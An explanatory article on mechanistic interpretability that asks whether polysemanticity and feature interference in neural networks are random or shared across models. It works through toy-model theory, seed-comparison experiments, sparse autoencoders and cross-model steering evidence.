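# Is polysemanticity in neural networks random, or structured in the same way across models?

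## Polysemanticity, superposition and three things that could be random

Polysemanticity is the tendency of single neurons in an artificial neural network to respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in a small language model, for example, responds to academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests (the messages that browsers send to web servers). A researcher who sees that this neuron is active can infer little about the input. Such neurons are therefore a central problem for mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the internal parts of a trained network to try to explain how it computes its outputs.

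Researchers disagree about how such mixtures arise, and especially about how much of the mixing is due to chance. If the same mixtures appear in every language model, researchers can expect findings from a small open model to hold in a large closed one, but if every training run produces its own, they have to start again with each model. Part of the disagreement comes from the word "random", which can apply to at least three different things, and separating them takes a little geometry.

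### Neurons, features and directions

A neural network processes its input in layers of neurons. For a given input, each neuron outputs a number, its activation. The activations of all *m* neurons in a layer form a vector, a point in an *m*-dimensional space with one axis per neuron, called the layer's activation space. A language model produces such a vector in every layer for every token (a word or part of a word).

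A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "is a place name". This definition is loose. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, which popularized most of this vocabulary, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions without fully committing to any: any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, or any property for which a large enough network would reliably have a dedicated neuron. They wrote with the third in mind. It assumes that the same features recur across networks, but leaves open whether those features overlap in the same way.

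The same report treats features as directions. Each feature *i* has a feature direction $w_i$ in activation space, and when the feature is present with strength $f_i$, the network adds $f_i$ times $w_i$ to the activation vector. With *d* features the whole vector is

$$h = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + \dots + f_d w_d.$$

The best-known evidence for this picture comes from word embeddings, the vectors that language models use for words. The vector for "king", minus the vector for "man", plus the vector for "woman", is close to the vector for "queen". A feature can still be a very complicated function of the text, because only the last step, from feature strengths to activations, has to be a plain sum.

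### Superposition and interference

A space with *m* dimensions has room for only *m* directions at right angles to one another. A network that represents more than *m* features in it must therefore let some of their directions overlap, which is called superposition. Elhage and colleagues note that the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so a layer with a few hundred neurons has room for a great many features that overlap only slightly.

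The cost appears when a later part of the network tries to read a feature back. The simplest way to read feature *i* is to take the dot product of the activation vector with $w_i$, which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up. Let every feature direction have length 1. The dot product of two directions is then the cosine of the angle between them: 1 if they coincide, 0 if they are perpendicular, −1 if they are opposite. Putting the sum for *h* into the dot product gives

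$$w_i \cdot h = f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (w_i \cdot w_j)\, f_j.$$

The readout is the feature's own value plus interference, which is the sum of the values of all other active features, each weighted by its overlap with feature *i*. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) call these two parts signal and cross-talk in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the theory. They also give a more general version in which the network reads feature *i* along another direction $v_i$, and the weights are the overlaps between $v_i$ and each $w_j$. Interference depends only on the feature directions when the readout direction is $w_i$ itself.

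Three features in two dimensions are enough to show how superposition works. If the features are "place name", "number" and "colour", and their directions are 120° apart, the cosine between each pair is −1/2. This example comes from Shi and colleagues, with names added for the features. The directions form a triangle, which is one of the shapes that Elhage and colleagues found in small trained networks.

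Suppose the input contains only a place name, with strength 1. The three readouts are 1, −1/2 and −1/2. Many networks pass these through a ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged, which gives 1, 0 and 0. This matches the input exactly, even though three features share two dimensions. If a place name and a number are both present with strength 1, each has a readout of 1 − 1/2 = 1/2, and colour has a readout of −1, which the ReLU turns into zero. The network has found the right features, but at half their true strength. If all three features are present with equal strength, their directions cancel and the activation vector is zero, so no decoder can distinguish this input from an empty one.

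The arrangement works as long as the features rarely appear in the same input, because interference causes problems mainly when two overlapping features are present together. Sparsity, meaning that any one feature is absent from most inputs, is therefore central to the theory. If each of the three features is present on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, then out of 10,000 inputs about 294 contain exactly one of them and about 3 contain two or more.

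### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Superposition makes polysemantic neurons unavoidable because, when there are more features than neurons, some neuron has to take part in representing more than one feature. But a network can have polysemantic neurons without superposition.

Suppose two neurons represent two features, with place name along the first neuron's axis and number along the second's, so that each neuron carries one feature. Rotating both directions by 45° moves place name to (0.71, 0.71) and number to (−0.71, 0.71). The first neuron's activation is then 0.71 times the place-name value minus 0.71 times the number value, and the second neuron's is 0.71 times their sum. Both neurons now respond to both features, so both are polysemantic. But the two directions are still orthogonal, since their dot product is −0.5 + 0.5 = 0. Each feature can therefore be read out without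 interference from the other, and rotating back restores the original arrangement with no information lost. Shi and colleagues use this example to argue that superposition should be defined by the overlaps between feature directions, without reference to neurons.

Whether a real network would end up in such a rotated arrangement depends on whether the layer has what Elhage and colleagues call a privileged basis. Word embeddings and the residual stream (the running vector that the layers of a language model read from and add to) lack one, because no function acts on their neurons one at a time. One can rotate the space and undo the rotation in the next set of weights without changing what the model computes, so nothing ties features to the axes. A layer has a privileged basis when a function such as the ReLU acts on each neuron separately. There is then some pressure during training for features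 to line up with the axes, though they do not always do so.

A neuron can also seem polysemantic partly because observers have misread it. The most famous polysemantic neuron, in the early image-recognition network InceptionV1, responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. In October 2026 Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, that he and others had misread this and other classic examples, and that this neuron detects a V shape. *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, in IBTimes UK, reported that the neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, and that rounded shapes have the opposite effect on it. Cammarata's preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a modern open language model, treated the positive and negative sides of each neuron as separate "neuron poles". It classified about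 90% of the poles as having one main function, about 7% as having two related functions and 2–4% as not yet understood.

IBTimes UK reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the essay's standard for a single-meaning neuron too loose and thought several of its examples still looked polysemantic. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep active on each token to leave their predictions almost unchanged. In Google's Gemma 3 series, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as models grew, but the number needed rose about twentyfold from the smallest model to the largest.

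In the same essay, Cammarata also explains what superposition would imply about chance. A network that combines unrelated things could have done so in many almost equally good ways, so the particular grouping carries almost no information. He thinks the groupings in real neurons are mostly related offshoots of one idea, and therefore not arbitrary. Someone can accept the implication and reject his view of the neurons, or the reverse. The V-shape dispute and the audit both concern neurons, so neither settles how the feature directions of a language model overlap.

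### Neuron assignment, interference pattern and overlap distribution

Suppose two networks represent the same features. They can still differ in three respects.

*Neuron assignment* is which neurons carry which features. It changes whenever the activation space rotates.

*The interference pattern* is the table of overlaps between all pairs of features. It is also called the Gram matrix, $W^\top W$, where the columns of *W* are the feature directions. Rotating all the directions together does not change it, because the angles between them stay the same.

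*The overlap distribution* is how many pairs in the interference pattern overlap by each amount, regardless of which pairs they are.

Rotating the evenly spaced triangle by 90° changes the neuron assignment but not the interference pattern. The neuron that responded most strongly to place names no longer responds to them, while every overlap is still −1/2. Because the overlaps are all equal, swapping the labels also leaves the pattern unchanged, so we need an uneven arrangement to separate the pattern from the distribution of overlaps. Suppose network A represents place name and number in opposite directions along the first neuron's axis, and colour along the second neuron's axis. Network B is network A rotated by 45°. Network C is network A with colour and number swapped. Network D is the triangle.

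| Network | Place–number overlap | Place–colour overlap | Number–colour overlap | Features that move neuron 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | 0 | 0 | place, number |
| B | −1 | 0 | 0 | place, number, colour |
| C | 0 | −1 | 0 | place, colour |
| D | −1/2 | −1/2 | −1/2 | place, number, colour |

A and B assign features to neurons differently but share an interference pattern. They differ only in their choice of axes, which a neuron-by-neuron comparison would miss. A and C have different interference patterns, since a number disturbs the readout of place names in one and a colour does so in the other. Their overlap distributions are still identical, with one pair at −1 and two pairs at 0. D also differs from the other three in its overlap distribution.

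Two networks with the same interference pattern must have the same distribution of overlaps, but the reverse isn't true, so agreement on the distribution alone can be very weak evidence of shared structure. In a space of 512 dimensions, the cosines between randomly chosen directions scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.04 (1/√512). Two networks that each assigned their features random directions would therefore produce nearly indistinguishable histograms of overlap, even though the same pairs would have no tendency to overlap in both. Showing that the same features overlap in both networks requires matching features between them and comparing the overlaps pair by pair. The overlaps may agree fully, partly or not at all.

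### Comparing models whose features nobody knows

The features are given in the toy examples, but in a language model researchers have to find them first. Four tools appear repeatedly in the evidence.

A seed is the number a computer uses to generate the random choices in a training run. In the toy networks in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025), the seed determines the initial weights and the sampling of the training data. For language models, it often determines the order of the data as well. The most direct way to see the effect of chance is to train a network twice, changing only the seed.

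A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that researchers train on another network's activations. It learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of just a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers take the dictionary's directions as estimates of the model's feature directions. *Signal in the Noise* (Gong, Lai and colleagues, 2025) used ready-made SAEs with 32,768 directions each for two small language models, Pythia-70M and GPT-2-Small. SAE training has randomness of its own, so a difference between two dictionaries may not reflect a difference between the models.

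A gloss is a short description of what an SAE feature responds to, usually written by a language model from examples of text that activate the feature. For example, Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts SAEs, gives one feature of Qwen3-32B the gloss "James Haley or names like James+last name". Researchers use glosses to decide whether two features are related in meaning. Gong and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write the glosses, converted each into a vector with a text-embedding model, and used the cosine between two of these vectors as the similarity in meaning. A separate cosine, between the two features' directions in the model, measures interference. The interesting pairs have a high cosine between their directions and a low cosine between their glosses.

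Steering means adding a chosen vector to a model's activations and watching how the output changes. *Anthropic decoded the vectors Claude uses to represent abstract concepts* (Lee, 2024) describes a public demonstration from 2024 in which Anthropic's researchers added a "Golden Gate Bridge" vector to Claude's internal representation of every word, and the chatbot brought the bridge into every answer. Steering is a natural test for interference because, by the readout formula, adding $\alpha$ times the direction of feature *j* shifts the readout of feature *i* by $\alpha\,(w_i \cdot w_j)$. If the two directions overlap, steering one feature also changes the readout of the other, even when their meanings are unrelated.

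### Two positions on interference

In a July 2025 note on Anthropic's interpretability site, Olah and colleagues call interference weights "essentially noise". An interference weight is a connection between two features that exists only because the features have to share too few dimensions. In their simplest toy network, which compresses features into a small layer and is trained to restore them, the connections between features are the entries of the matrix $W^\top W$. Ideally the network would pass each feature only to itself, so every off-diagonal entry is interference. These weights make the network's predictions worse or, at best, do not help. They reason that the weights would disappear if the network could be expanded to give every feature its own dimension and then trained a little further.

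In a footnote, they call this statement a simplification and list ways it fails. For instance, features are often not perfectly clean, so training might keep some interference weights unless something penalised them slightly. An expanded network might also use its extra room to create new superposition. They ask readers to treat the whole note like a colleague's preliminary results at a lab meeting. A 2026 follow-up, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, gives a firmer example from a trained one-layer language model. In that model, the token "IN" has its largest direct connection to "utions" as the next token, but "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever that connection affects the output, it makes the prediction worse.

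In a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICLR, Gong and colleagues argue that interference has a structure that carries over between models of different sizes and families (models in a family, such as Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma, share a developer, design and training recipe). Their evidence is that interference found in the two small models helped them shift the outputs of larger Llama and Gemma models. They present this as a challenge to theories that treat polysemanticity as an incidental by-product of training. On their conference slide they write that "Superposition in large language models is NOT random," but in the paper they claim only that *certain* structures persist. They also report that the carry-over was not salient for several kinds of feature, and they leave the origin of the regularity open.

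These positions conflict less than they appear to in the quotations, because "noise" and "random" mean different things. Olah and colleagues call interference noise mainly because it does nothing useful for the network. The "utions" connection is noise in that sense, and it would still be noise if every model trained on the same text had it. Useless overlaps could plausibly recur across models. Overlap does little harm to a network when two features almost never occur together, and which features occur together depends on the training text, which different models largely share. Training might therefore settle on many of the same low-interference pairs in each model, even though none of those overlaps would be useful.

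The conflict is over the interference pattern. Olah and colleagues trained their toy network from two seeds, stopped before training had converged, and found that the two runs' interference weights were independent. Gong and colleagues report that specific pairs, such as place names and programming-language data types, interfere in more than two models.

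## Mathematical arguments that chance decides which features overlap

Olah and colleagues' two toy runs ended with unrelated interference weights. There are mathematical reasons to expect this, but they rest on assumptions about the features that don't hold for real text. The simplest argument concerns networks that could represent their features without overlap.

### Collisions at the start of training

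Polysemantic neurons are usually explained by a network having more features to represent than it has neurons. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues, 2024) describes another origin, incidental polysemanticity, which can occur even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. A network's weights are random before training, so each neuron responds slightly more to some features than to others, and training amplifies these differences. If "dog" and "aeroplane" both happen to start out strongest on the same neuron, that neuron may end up representing both, even while other neurons represent no feature.

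*Incidental polysemanticity*, a preliminary report of the same work, gives the details. The network takes in *d* feature values, passes them through *m* hidden neurons (with *m* at least as large as *d*), and has to reproduce them at its output, which is ReLU($W^\top W f$). The training inputs contain one feature at a time. For each feature *i*, training tries to minimise

$$(1-\|w_i\|^2)^2 \;+\; \sum_{j\neq i}\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i\cdot w_j)^2 \;+\; \lambda\,\|w_i\|_1 .$$

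The first term pulls the length of the feature direction towards 1. The middle term penalises positive overlaps with other features. The last term is a small constant λ times the sum of the absolute values of the direction's entries. It is a regularisation penalty that pushes every weight towards zero.

The length term and the penalty make neurons compete for each feature. The length term increases each weight in proportion to its size, while the penalty shrinks every weight by a fixed amount, so large weights grow and small ones shrink to zero. The threshold for growth rises as the direction approaches its full length, and more weights fall below it until the feature has only one nonzero weight, most likely on the neuron where it started strongest.

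Suppose that training is concentrating two features on the same neuron. If their weights there have the same sign, their overlap is positive, and the middle term pushes both weights down until at least one reaches zero. If the signs differ, the overlap is negative and the ReLU sets it to zero. Sharing the neuron then doesn't increase the loss, so the neuron ends up representing both features.

The number of such neurons follows from a short calculation. Each feature is equally likely to start strongest on any of the *m* neurons, so two given features start on the same one with probability 1/*m*, and half the time their signs differ. There are *d*(*d* − 1)/2 pairs, which gives an expected

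$$\frac{d(d-1)}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{m}\cdot\frac{1}{2}\;\approx\;\frac{d^2}{4m}$$

polysemantic neurons. For 256 features and 256 neurons this is 64, a quarter of the layer. With 4,096 neurons, sixteen for every feature, it is still 4. Lecomte and colleagues trained networks with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons, and found that the trend held and that the factor of 1/4 was fairly accurate.

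The formula works even when the layer is crowded, which is a little surprising because several features then often start on the same neuron and the calculation counts every pair of them. A different calculation may explain why. Each neuron has room for two features, one per sign, so the layer has 2*m* places. If features that lose a place move to a random free one, the final arrangement is a random choice of *d* places out of 2*m*. The expected number of neurons with both places full is then *d*(*d* − 1)/(4*m* − 2), which is almost the same as the formula's result.

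Adding neurons removes these collisions only slowly. The expected number drops below one when *m* exceeds about *d*²/4, or 16,384 neurons for 256 features, whereas a layer can avoid superposition as soon as *m* reaches *d*. In this model, colliding features have a cosine of −1 and all other pairs have a cosine of 0. The starting weights determine which features collide, so the seed decides both the neuron assignment and the interference pattern, but the overlap distribution barely changes from run to run.

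It is unclear how far this carries over to real networks. In the setup studied, no training input contains two features, so features that share a neuron with opposite signs never cause an error. In the discussion below *Incidental polysemanticity*, one reader predicted that polysemanticity would fall sharply, perhaps to zero, if features appeared together often enough. The reply was that unrelated features seldom appear together in practice, but the experiment would be worth running. The preliminary report also acknowledges that few networks use this kind of penalty. The published paper adds noise in the neurons as another cause, so more kinds of networks could be affected. But the mechanism depends on neuron axes being meaningful, so it doesn't directly apply to the residual stream. It is also not known how much of the polysemanticity in real networks arises this way.

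### Relabelling equal features

The collision count treated all features alike, and that symmetry has consequences for networks with too few dimensions as well. Suppose that the features are independent, equally frequent and equally important. Take a trained network and swap the columns of *W* for "place name" and "number". The new network handles place names exactly as the old one handled numbers. Since the two features have the same statistics, its average error is the same. In symbols, for any permutation matrix *P* (a matrix that only reorders the features),

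$$L(WP) = L(W),$$

where *L* is the expected loss. *Analytic Study of Families of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) proves a statement of this kind for networks that learn to imitate a target network with one neuron per input. Reordering the neurons or the inputs leaves the loss unchanged.

If the random starting weights also favour no feature, training is equally likely to produce any relabelling of a solution. Every pair of features is then equally likely to overlap, and only the seed determines which pairs do. The number of possible pairings grows very quickly with the number of features. Twenty features can form ten opposite pairs in 654,729,075 ways, and two of these pairings chosen at random would share about half a pair on average (10/19). The exception is an arrangement such as the triangle, where relabelling the features doesn't change which ones overlap.

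*The Persian Rug* (2024) reaches a related result for toy models with many features. The loss in these models depends on a few summary quantities, including how strongly each feature reaches its own output and how much the interference from all the others varies. The trained networks were statistically symmetric, meaning these quantities were roughly the same for every feature. Artificial weights with this symmetry, and with the quantities set to their best values, performed as well as the trained ones, so the particular overlaps that training produced gave the network no advantage.

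### Unequal frequencies and shared contexts

Real features are not interchangeable, and a small example is enough to break the symmetry. Let two features of strength 1 point in opposite directions, with a ReLU decoder to read them. Shi and colleagues work through this case. The readout is exact when one feature is present, but when both are, they cancel and the decoder reads both as absent. That is a squared error of 2, so the average cost of the shared dimension is

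$$2\cdot P(\text{both features present}).$$

Suppose four independent features share two dimensions as two opposite pairs. Two of the features are common, appearing on 10% of inputs, and two are rare, appearing on 1%. Pairing common with common and rare with rare gives a loss of 2 × (0.01 + 0.0001) = 0.0202. Pairing each common feature with a rare one gives a loss of 2 × (0.001 + 0.001) = 0.004, about a fifth as much. Of the three possible ways to form the pairs, one therefore has a higher loss. The other two differ only by swapping features of equal frequency, so they have the same loss, and which one the model learns depends on the seed.

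Features that share contexts restrict the choice further. Let all four features appear on 1% of inputs, but let half of the inputs with a place name also contain a postcode. These two now appear together on 0.5% of inputs, fifty times as often as two independent features would, and putting them in opposite directions costs fifty times as much. Models trained on similar text could therefore favour the same pairs, contrary to the symmetry argument. (Features that often appear together can also help each other's readout if their directions align, as some toy networks show.)

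The penalty formula contains the joint probability of two features, not their correlation. For example, two independent features that each appear on half of all inputs have zero correlation, yet they appear together on a quarter of inputs. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) draws the same distinction for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and shows that their polysemanticity results from co-occurrence rather than correlation. However, frequent co-occurrence leads an SAE to mix features, whereas in the toy network it increases the penalty for giving features opposite directions.

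Strictly speaking, the symmetry argument fails for real features, but it may still be a good approximation for many of them, because the differences in loss that break the symmetry can be tiny. With two features of frequency *p* and two of frequency *q*, the loss is 2(*p* − *q*)² higher for the worse pairing than for the better ones. For frequencies of 10% and 1% the difference is 0.0162, but for 0.1% and 0.11% it is 0.00000002. Training may well end before such a small difference has any effect, in which case the starting weights determine which features overlap, much as they would for identical features. Chance should matter most among rare features of similar frequency that seldom occur together, and least among common features and features from the same contexts.

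### What an optimum fixes

Even a network that reaches the best possible loss may have a lot of freedom left. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, make this precise with a quantity they call capacity, the fraction of a dimension that a feature has to itself:

$$C_i = \frac{(w_i\cdot w_i)^2}{\sum_j (w_i\cdot w_j)^2}.$$

The sum in the denominator includes *j* = *i*, so a feature at right angles to all others has capacity 1. Each feature in the triangle has capacity 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3. In network A from the earlier table, place name and number have capacity 1/2 each and colour has capacity 1. The capacities add up to 2 in both cases, which is the number of dimensions. Scherlis and colleagues proved that the total can never exceed the number of dimensions.

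They then solved one model exactly. The network has to compute a weighted sum of squared feature values, where the weight $v_i$ sets the importance of feature *i*. For independent features with mean 0 and variance 1, the expected error is

$$(k-1)\sum_i (n_i - v_i)^2 + 2\sum_{i\neq j}(w_i\cdot w_j)^2,$$

where $n_i$ is the squared length of $w_i$ and *k* is the kurtosis, which is high when a feature is usually zero and occasionally large. A feature that is present on 1% of inputs, with its strength spread evenly around zero, has a kurtosis of 180. When *k* is above 3, the value for a bell curve, the best solution gives the most important features a dimension each, drops the least important ones and lets those in between share. At or below 3, features never need to share.

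The second sum is the cost of interference. By the definition of capacity, it equals

$$2\sum_i \left(\frac{n_i^2}{C_i} - n_i^2\right),$$

and this expression no longer mentions pairs. The loss depends on how much squared overlap each feature has in total, and it makes no difference which other features are responsible. This is true even when the features differ in importance, so differences in importance alone do not settle who overlaps with whom.

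Four equally important features in two dimensions can be arranged in many ways that give the same loss. Place name can be at right angles to number, and colour at right angles to date, with the second pair turned by any angle φ relative to the first. Place name then overlaps with colour by cos φ and with date by sin φ, up to sign. The squares of these overlaps always add up to 1, so every feature keeps a capacity of 1/2 and the loss is the same at every angle. The interference pattern and the distribution of overlaps do change with φ. At φ = 0, place name and colour point in the same direction, while at 45°, place name overlaps by 0.71 with both colour and date.

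Scherlis and colleagues also showed that every arrangement using the full capacity has the form *W* = *QBP*. The matrix *B* sorts the directions into groups at right angles to one another, *P* decides which feature takes which place, and *Q* rotates the result. *Q* changes only the neuron assignment, while *P* can change the interference pattern. However, the loss function influences *B*. Their model forms one large group, while the ReLU networks of Elhage and colleagues often form many small ones, such as opposite pairs, so each feature there overlaps with only a few others.

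All of this assumes that features are independent. If they weren't, how much each pair's overlap affects the loss would depend on how often the two features are large together, so it would matter again which features overlap.

### Efficient codes can be arbitrary

Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, do not regard polysemanticity as an accident. They call it, together with superposition, "the default for efficient encoding of information". A layer that reserves a neuron for each feature wastes most of its neurons most of the time, because most features are absent. They calculate how many dimensions per feature an ideal code would need if each feature is absent with probability *S* and carries *H* bits of information when present:

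$$R = 1 - S + \frac{1}{H}\bigl(-S\log S - (1-S)\log(1-S)\bigr).$$

The 1 − *S* term is the capacity needed to represent the values of the features that are present, and the rest is the capacity needed to identify those features. With *S* = 0.99 and *H* = 16, *R* is about 0.015, so one dimension could represent about 66 features. The formula fits the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues well, except where training got stuck in arrangements that were robust but less compact.

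Noise is another reason they expect mixed neurons. Dropout, a common training technique, switches off a random fraction *D* of the neurons in a layer. A code without redundancy loses that fraction of its remaining capacity at every layer, so it keeps (1 − *D*)^*N* after *N* layers. A code that spreads information over several neurons can correct the errors and keep 1 − *D*. With 20% dropout and five layers, the first code keeps 33% of its capacity and the second keeps 80%. Noise also plays a role in the account of Lecomte and colleagues, but there it helps make an accidental overlap permanent, whereas here it makes spreading information useful.

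A code can easily be both efficient and random. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, proved that efficient codes exist by choosing the code words at random. Marshall and Kirchner's formula contains only *S* and *H*, and its derivation assumes that all features are independent and have the same distribution. Those are the conditions of the symmetry argument, so any relabelling of an ideal code is equally ideal. Their theory therefore predicts how much sharing a network should have, but not which features share.

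### How much random directions overlap

Anyone who measures overlaps in a real model needs to know what chance alone would produce. Two random vectors of length 1 in *m* dimensions can be rotated together so that one lies along the first axis. The cosine between them is then the first coordinate of the other vector. The squares of that vector's *m* coordinates add up to 1 and all have the same mean, so the mean squared cosine is 1/*m*. The typical size of an overlap is therefore 1/√*m*, which is about 0.04 for 512 dimensions (the width of Pythia-70M) and 0.016 for 4,096.

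Large overlaps are much rarer than these averages might suggest. The probability density of a cosine *t* is proportional to $(1-t^2)^{(m-3)/2}$, which falls steeply as *t* moves away from 0 when *m* is large. *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (2013) proves that the angles among many random points follow the distribution for a single pair, even though each point belongs to many pairs. One can therefore compare a histogram of all the overlaps with this formula.

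At a width of *m* = 512, a random pair of directions has a cosine above 0.1 with a probability of about 1.2%, or 2.4% if cosines below −0.1 count too. The probability of a cosine above 0.4 is about 2 in 10²¹. A dictionary of 32,768 directions, the size that Gong and colleagues used, contains about 537 million pairs. If its directions were random, about 6 million pairs would exceed 0.1, the largest cosine would be around 0.26, and almost certainly no pair would exceed 0.4. At *m* = 4,096, the probability of exceeding even 0.1 falls to about 7 in 100 billion.

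Average overlap is a much weaker test. Shi and colleagues give the smallest possible sum of squared overlaps for *d* directions of length 1 in *m* dimensions as *d*(*d* − *m*)/*m*, counting each pair in both orders. Random directions have an expected sum of *d*(*d* − 1)/*m*. With twice as many features as dimensions, the best arrangement therefore has about half the squared overlap of a random one. With 32,768 features in 512 dimensions, the best arrangement has 98.4% as much as a random one. In a layer that full, training and chance would produce nearly the same average, so telling them apart would require looking at individual overlaps.

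A cosine of 0.4 between two features still has more than one possible explanation. Real feature directions may not use all the available dimensions equally. If they lay mostly within 100 of the 512 dimensions, overlaps of 0.1 would be typical, and ordinary pairs would look unusual when compared with random directions in the full space. Chance can also decide which features are paired even when their overlap is far too large for random directions. The colliding features of Lecomte and colleagues have a cosine of −1, the strongest overlap possible, yet a new seed would have paired them differently.

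## Experiments on networks whose features are known in advance

The symmetry argument implies that the random seed should determine which features overlap if all of them have the same statistics, and that the training data should narrow the possibilities if some features occur together more often than others. Researchers have mostly tested this on small networks, where they choose the features, generate the inputs, and read every overlap directly from the trained weights.

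### Pairs, triangles and pentagons

Most of these experiments use some version of the network that Elhage and colleagues introduced in 2022, which compresses a list *x* of feature values and then tries to restore it:

$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b).$$

Here *b* contains one adjustable offset, called a bias, for each feature. Each feature is zero on some fraction of inputs and a random number between 0 and 1 on the rest.

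When a network has two dimensions to represent five features of decreasing importance, the result depends on how rare the features are. If they are always present, the network gives the two most important features a dimension each and drops the other three. If each is absent from 80% of inputs, the network represents four features as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it represents all five as a pentagon. Opposite pairs appear before the pentagon as features become rarer because the ReLU removes the negative interference within each pair. Neighbours in a pentagon are 72° apart and have a cosine of 0.31, so each feature also produces an unwanted positive signal in its neighbours. The network suppresses these signals with negative biases.

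The same shapes appeared in a larger network with 400 identical features and 30 dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculated the capacity of each feature and found that the values clustered at a few fractions, including 3/4 for features arranged in tetrahedra, 2/3 for triangles, 1/2 for opposite pairs and 2/5 for pentagons. Each shape lay at right angles to the others, so a feature interfered only with the few features in its own shape. The overlap distribution was therefore very regular, but the interference pattern can still vary, because identical features can trade places in a pentagon without changing the loss. Elhage and colleagues also suspected that some of this geometry is specific to their toy network.

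Chance can also affect the shapes. When one of five features became about 2.5 times rarer than the rest, the best arrangement changed from a pentagon to two pairs of opposite directions, with the rare feature dropped. But switching from one shape to another during training is difficult, and training often ended in an arrangement that was not the best. Two seeds can therefore produce different overlap distributions from the same data.

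Elhage and colleagues also asked whether polysemantic neurons should group the same features in different models. If the groupings were random, they noted, one could detect polysemantic neurons by comparing two models. Their experiments with correlated features suggested that the groupings are not random. In one, they trained several networks with two dimensions on two pairs of features. The features in a pair always appeared together, and the networks put them at right angles. In another experiment, the features in a pair never appeared together, and the networks put them in opposite directions.

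Four features can form two opposite pairs in three ways. If features always appear together, that correlation rules out one of the three, and the random seed determines which of the other two the network learns. Only one pairing remains if features never appear together.

Networks can keep correlated features at right angles only when there is enough room. With three sets of two correlated features in two dimensions, the networks placed the features of each set side by side. With still less room, they merged the two into a single direction. In a network with ten dimensions and two sets of ten correlated features, the features within each set were nearly perpendicular to one another, and the interference was between the sets. If every feature in one set is opposite a partner in the other, there are 3,628,800 possible pairings, and the correlations don't favour any of them.

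### Two seeds side by side

Olah and colleagues ran the most direct test of the role of chance in this kind of network. They used 100 independent features, each present on 2% of inputs, and 20 dimensions. They trained the network twice with different seeds, then plotted each entry of $W^\top W$ as a point, with its value in one network on the horizontal axis and its value in the other on the vertical axis.

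The 100 "real" weights, which connect each feature to itself, were clearly positive in both networks. The interference weights were independent between the networks, so a large overlap between two features in one network did not help predict the overlap between the same two features in the other.

Olah and colleagues had stopped training early because the resulting weights looked more like those of a real language model. When they trained for longer, the real weights agreed perfectly and the interference weights became more structured, but the interference weights still did not agree. Their other fully trained networks suggest what this structure may be. When every feature was present on a quarter of inputs, the angles between features were those of a pentagon, 72° and 144°. When features were present on only one input in a thousand, the features formed no clean shape, but no overlap exceeded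 a certain size. It therefore seems that longer training makes the distribution of overlaps more regular, while the seed still determines which pairs have which overlap. The evidence is thin, since the note is preliminary and rests on a few small networks.

The same note suggests that seeds are not always independent. A second toy network was trained to apply a random matrix to the features instead of passing them through. Olah and colleagues found it tricky to choose settings that kept the scatter plot informative, partly because they had to avoid settings where both seeds always arrived at the same best arrangement. A single arrangement could be best perhaps because a random matrix gives every feature a different role, so the features are no longer interchangeable.

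*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) supports the view that interference weights are useless in this second kind of task. Its method learns to rank the parts of a network by their effect on the output. In a toy network with 128 features, keeping the highest-ranked weights and setting the rest to zero gave a lower loss than the original network. Interference weights are harder to recognise in a trained language model. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* found helpful and harmful connections at every size, so removing the small ones would not separate the two kinds. If interference always changed with the random seed, comparing models trained from two seeds would help tell them apart.

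In a third comparison, Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025, *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*) trained pairs of networks with 64 independent features and 8, 16 or 32 hidden neurons. They selected the features that both networks in a pair represented and looked for the best match between neurons. Almost no neuron had a counterpart with a correlation above 0.5. They then trained an SAE on each network and compared the SAE directions. Agreement was much higher for the networks with 16 and 32 neurons, and close to its maximum for those with 32. The two networks in a pair represented largely the same features but spread them over their neurons differently.

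This is good evidence that the neuron assignment depends on the seed, but we can infer little from it about the interference pattern. Longon and colleagues calculate that a neuron that mixes *n* features equally has a correlation of only 1/√*n* with a neuron dedicated to one of them, which is 0.45 for five features. Two networks with the same overlaps between features could therefore score below 0.5 if one were a rotated version of the other.

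### Small input changes as a measurement

Comparing tables of cosines shows whether two networks arrange their features similarly, but not whether the similarity affects their behavior. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) measured both the similarity and its effect in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. Their network receives a block of numbers for each of several classes and must output the class whose numbers have the largest sum. It first compresses the input into fewer dimensions than there are classes, so the class directions have to overlap.

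They then looked for perturbations, small changes to the input that change the network's answer without changing the correct one. Since the correct answer is just the largest sum, they could recalculate it after every change. They proved that the most effective perturbation for moving the answer from class *a* to class *b* changes input *i* by an amount

$$\delta_i \;\propto\; v_i \cdot (w_b - w_a).$$

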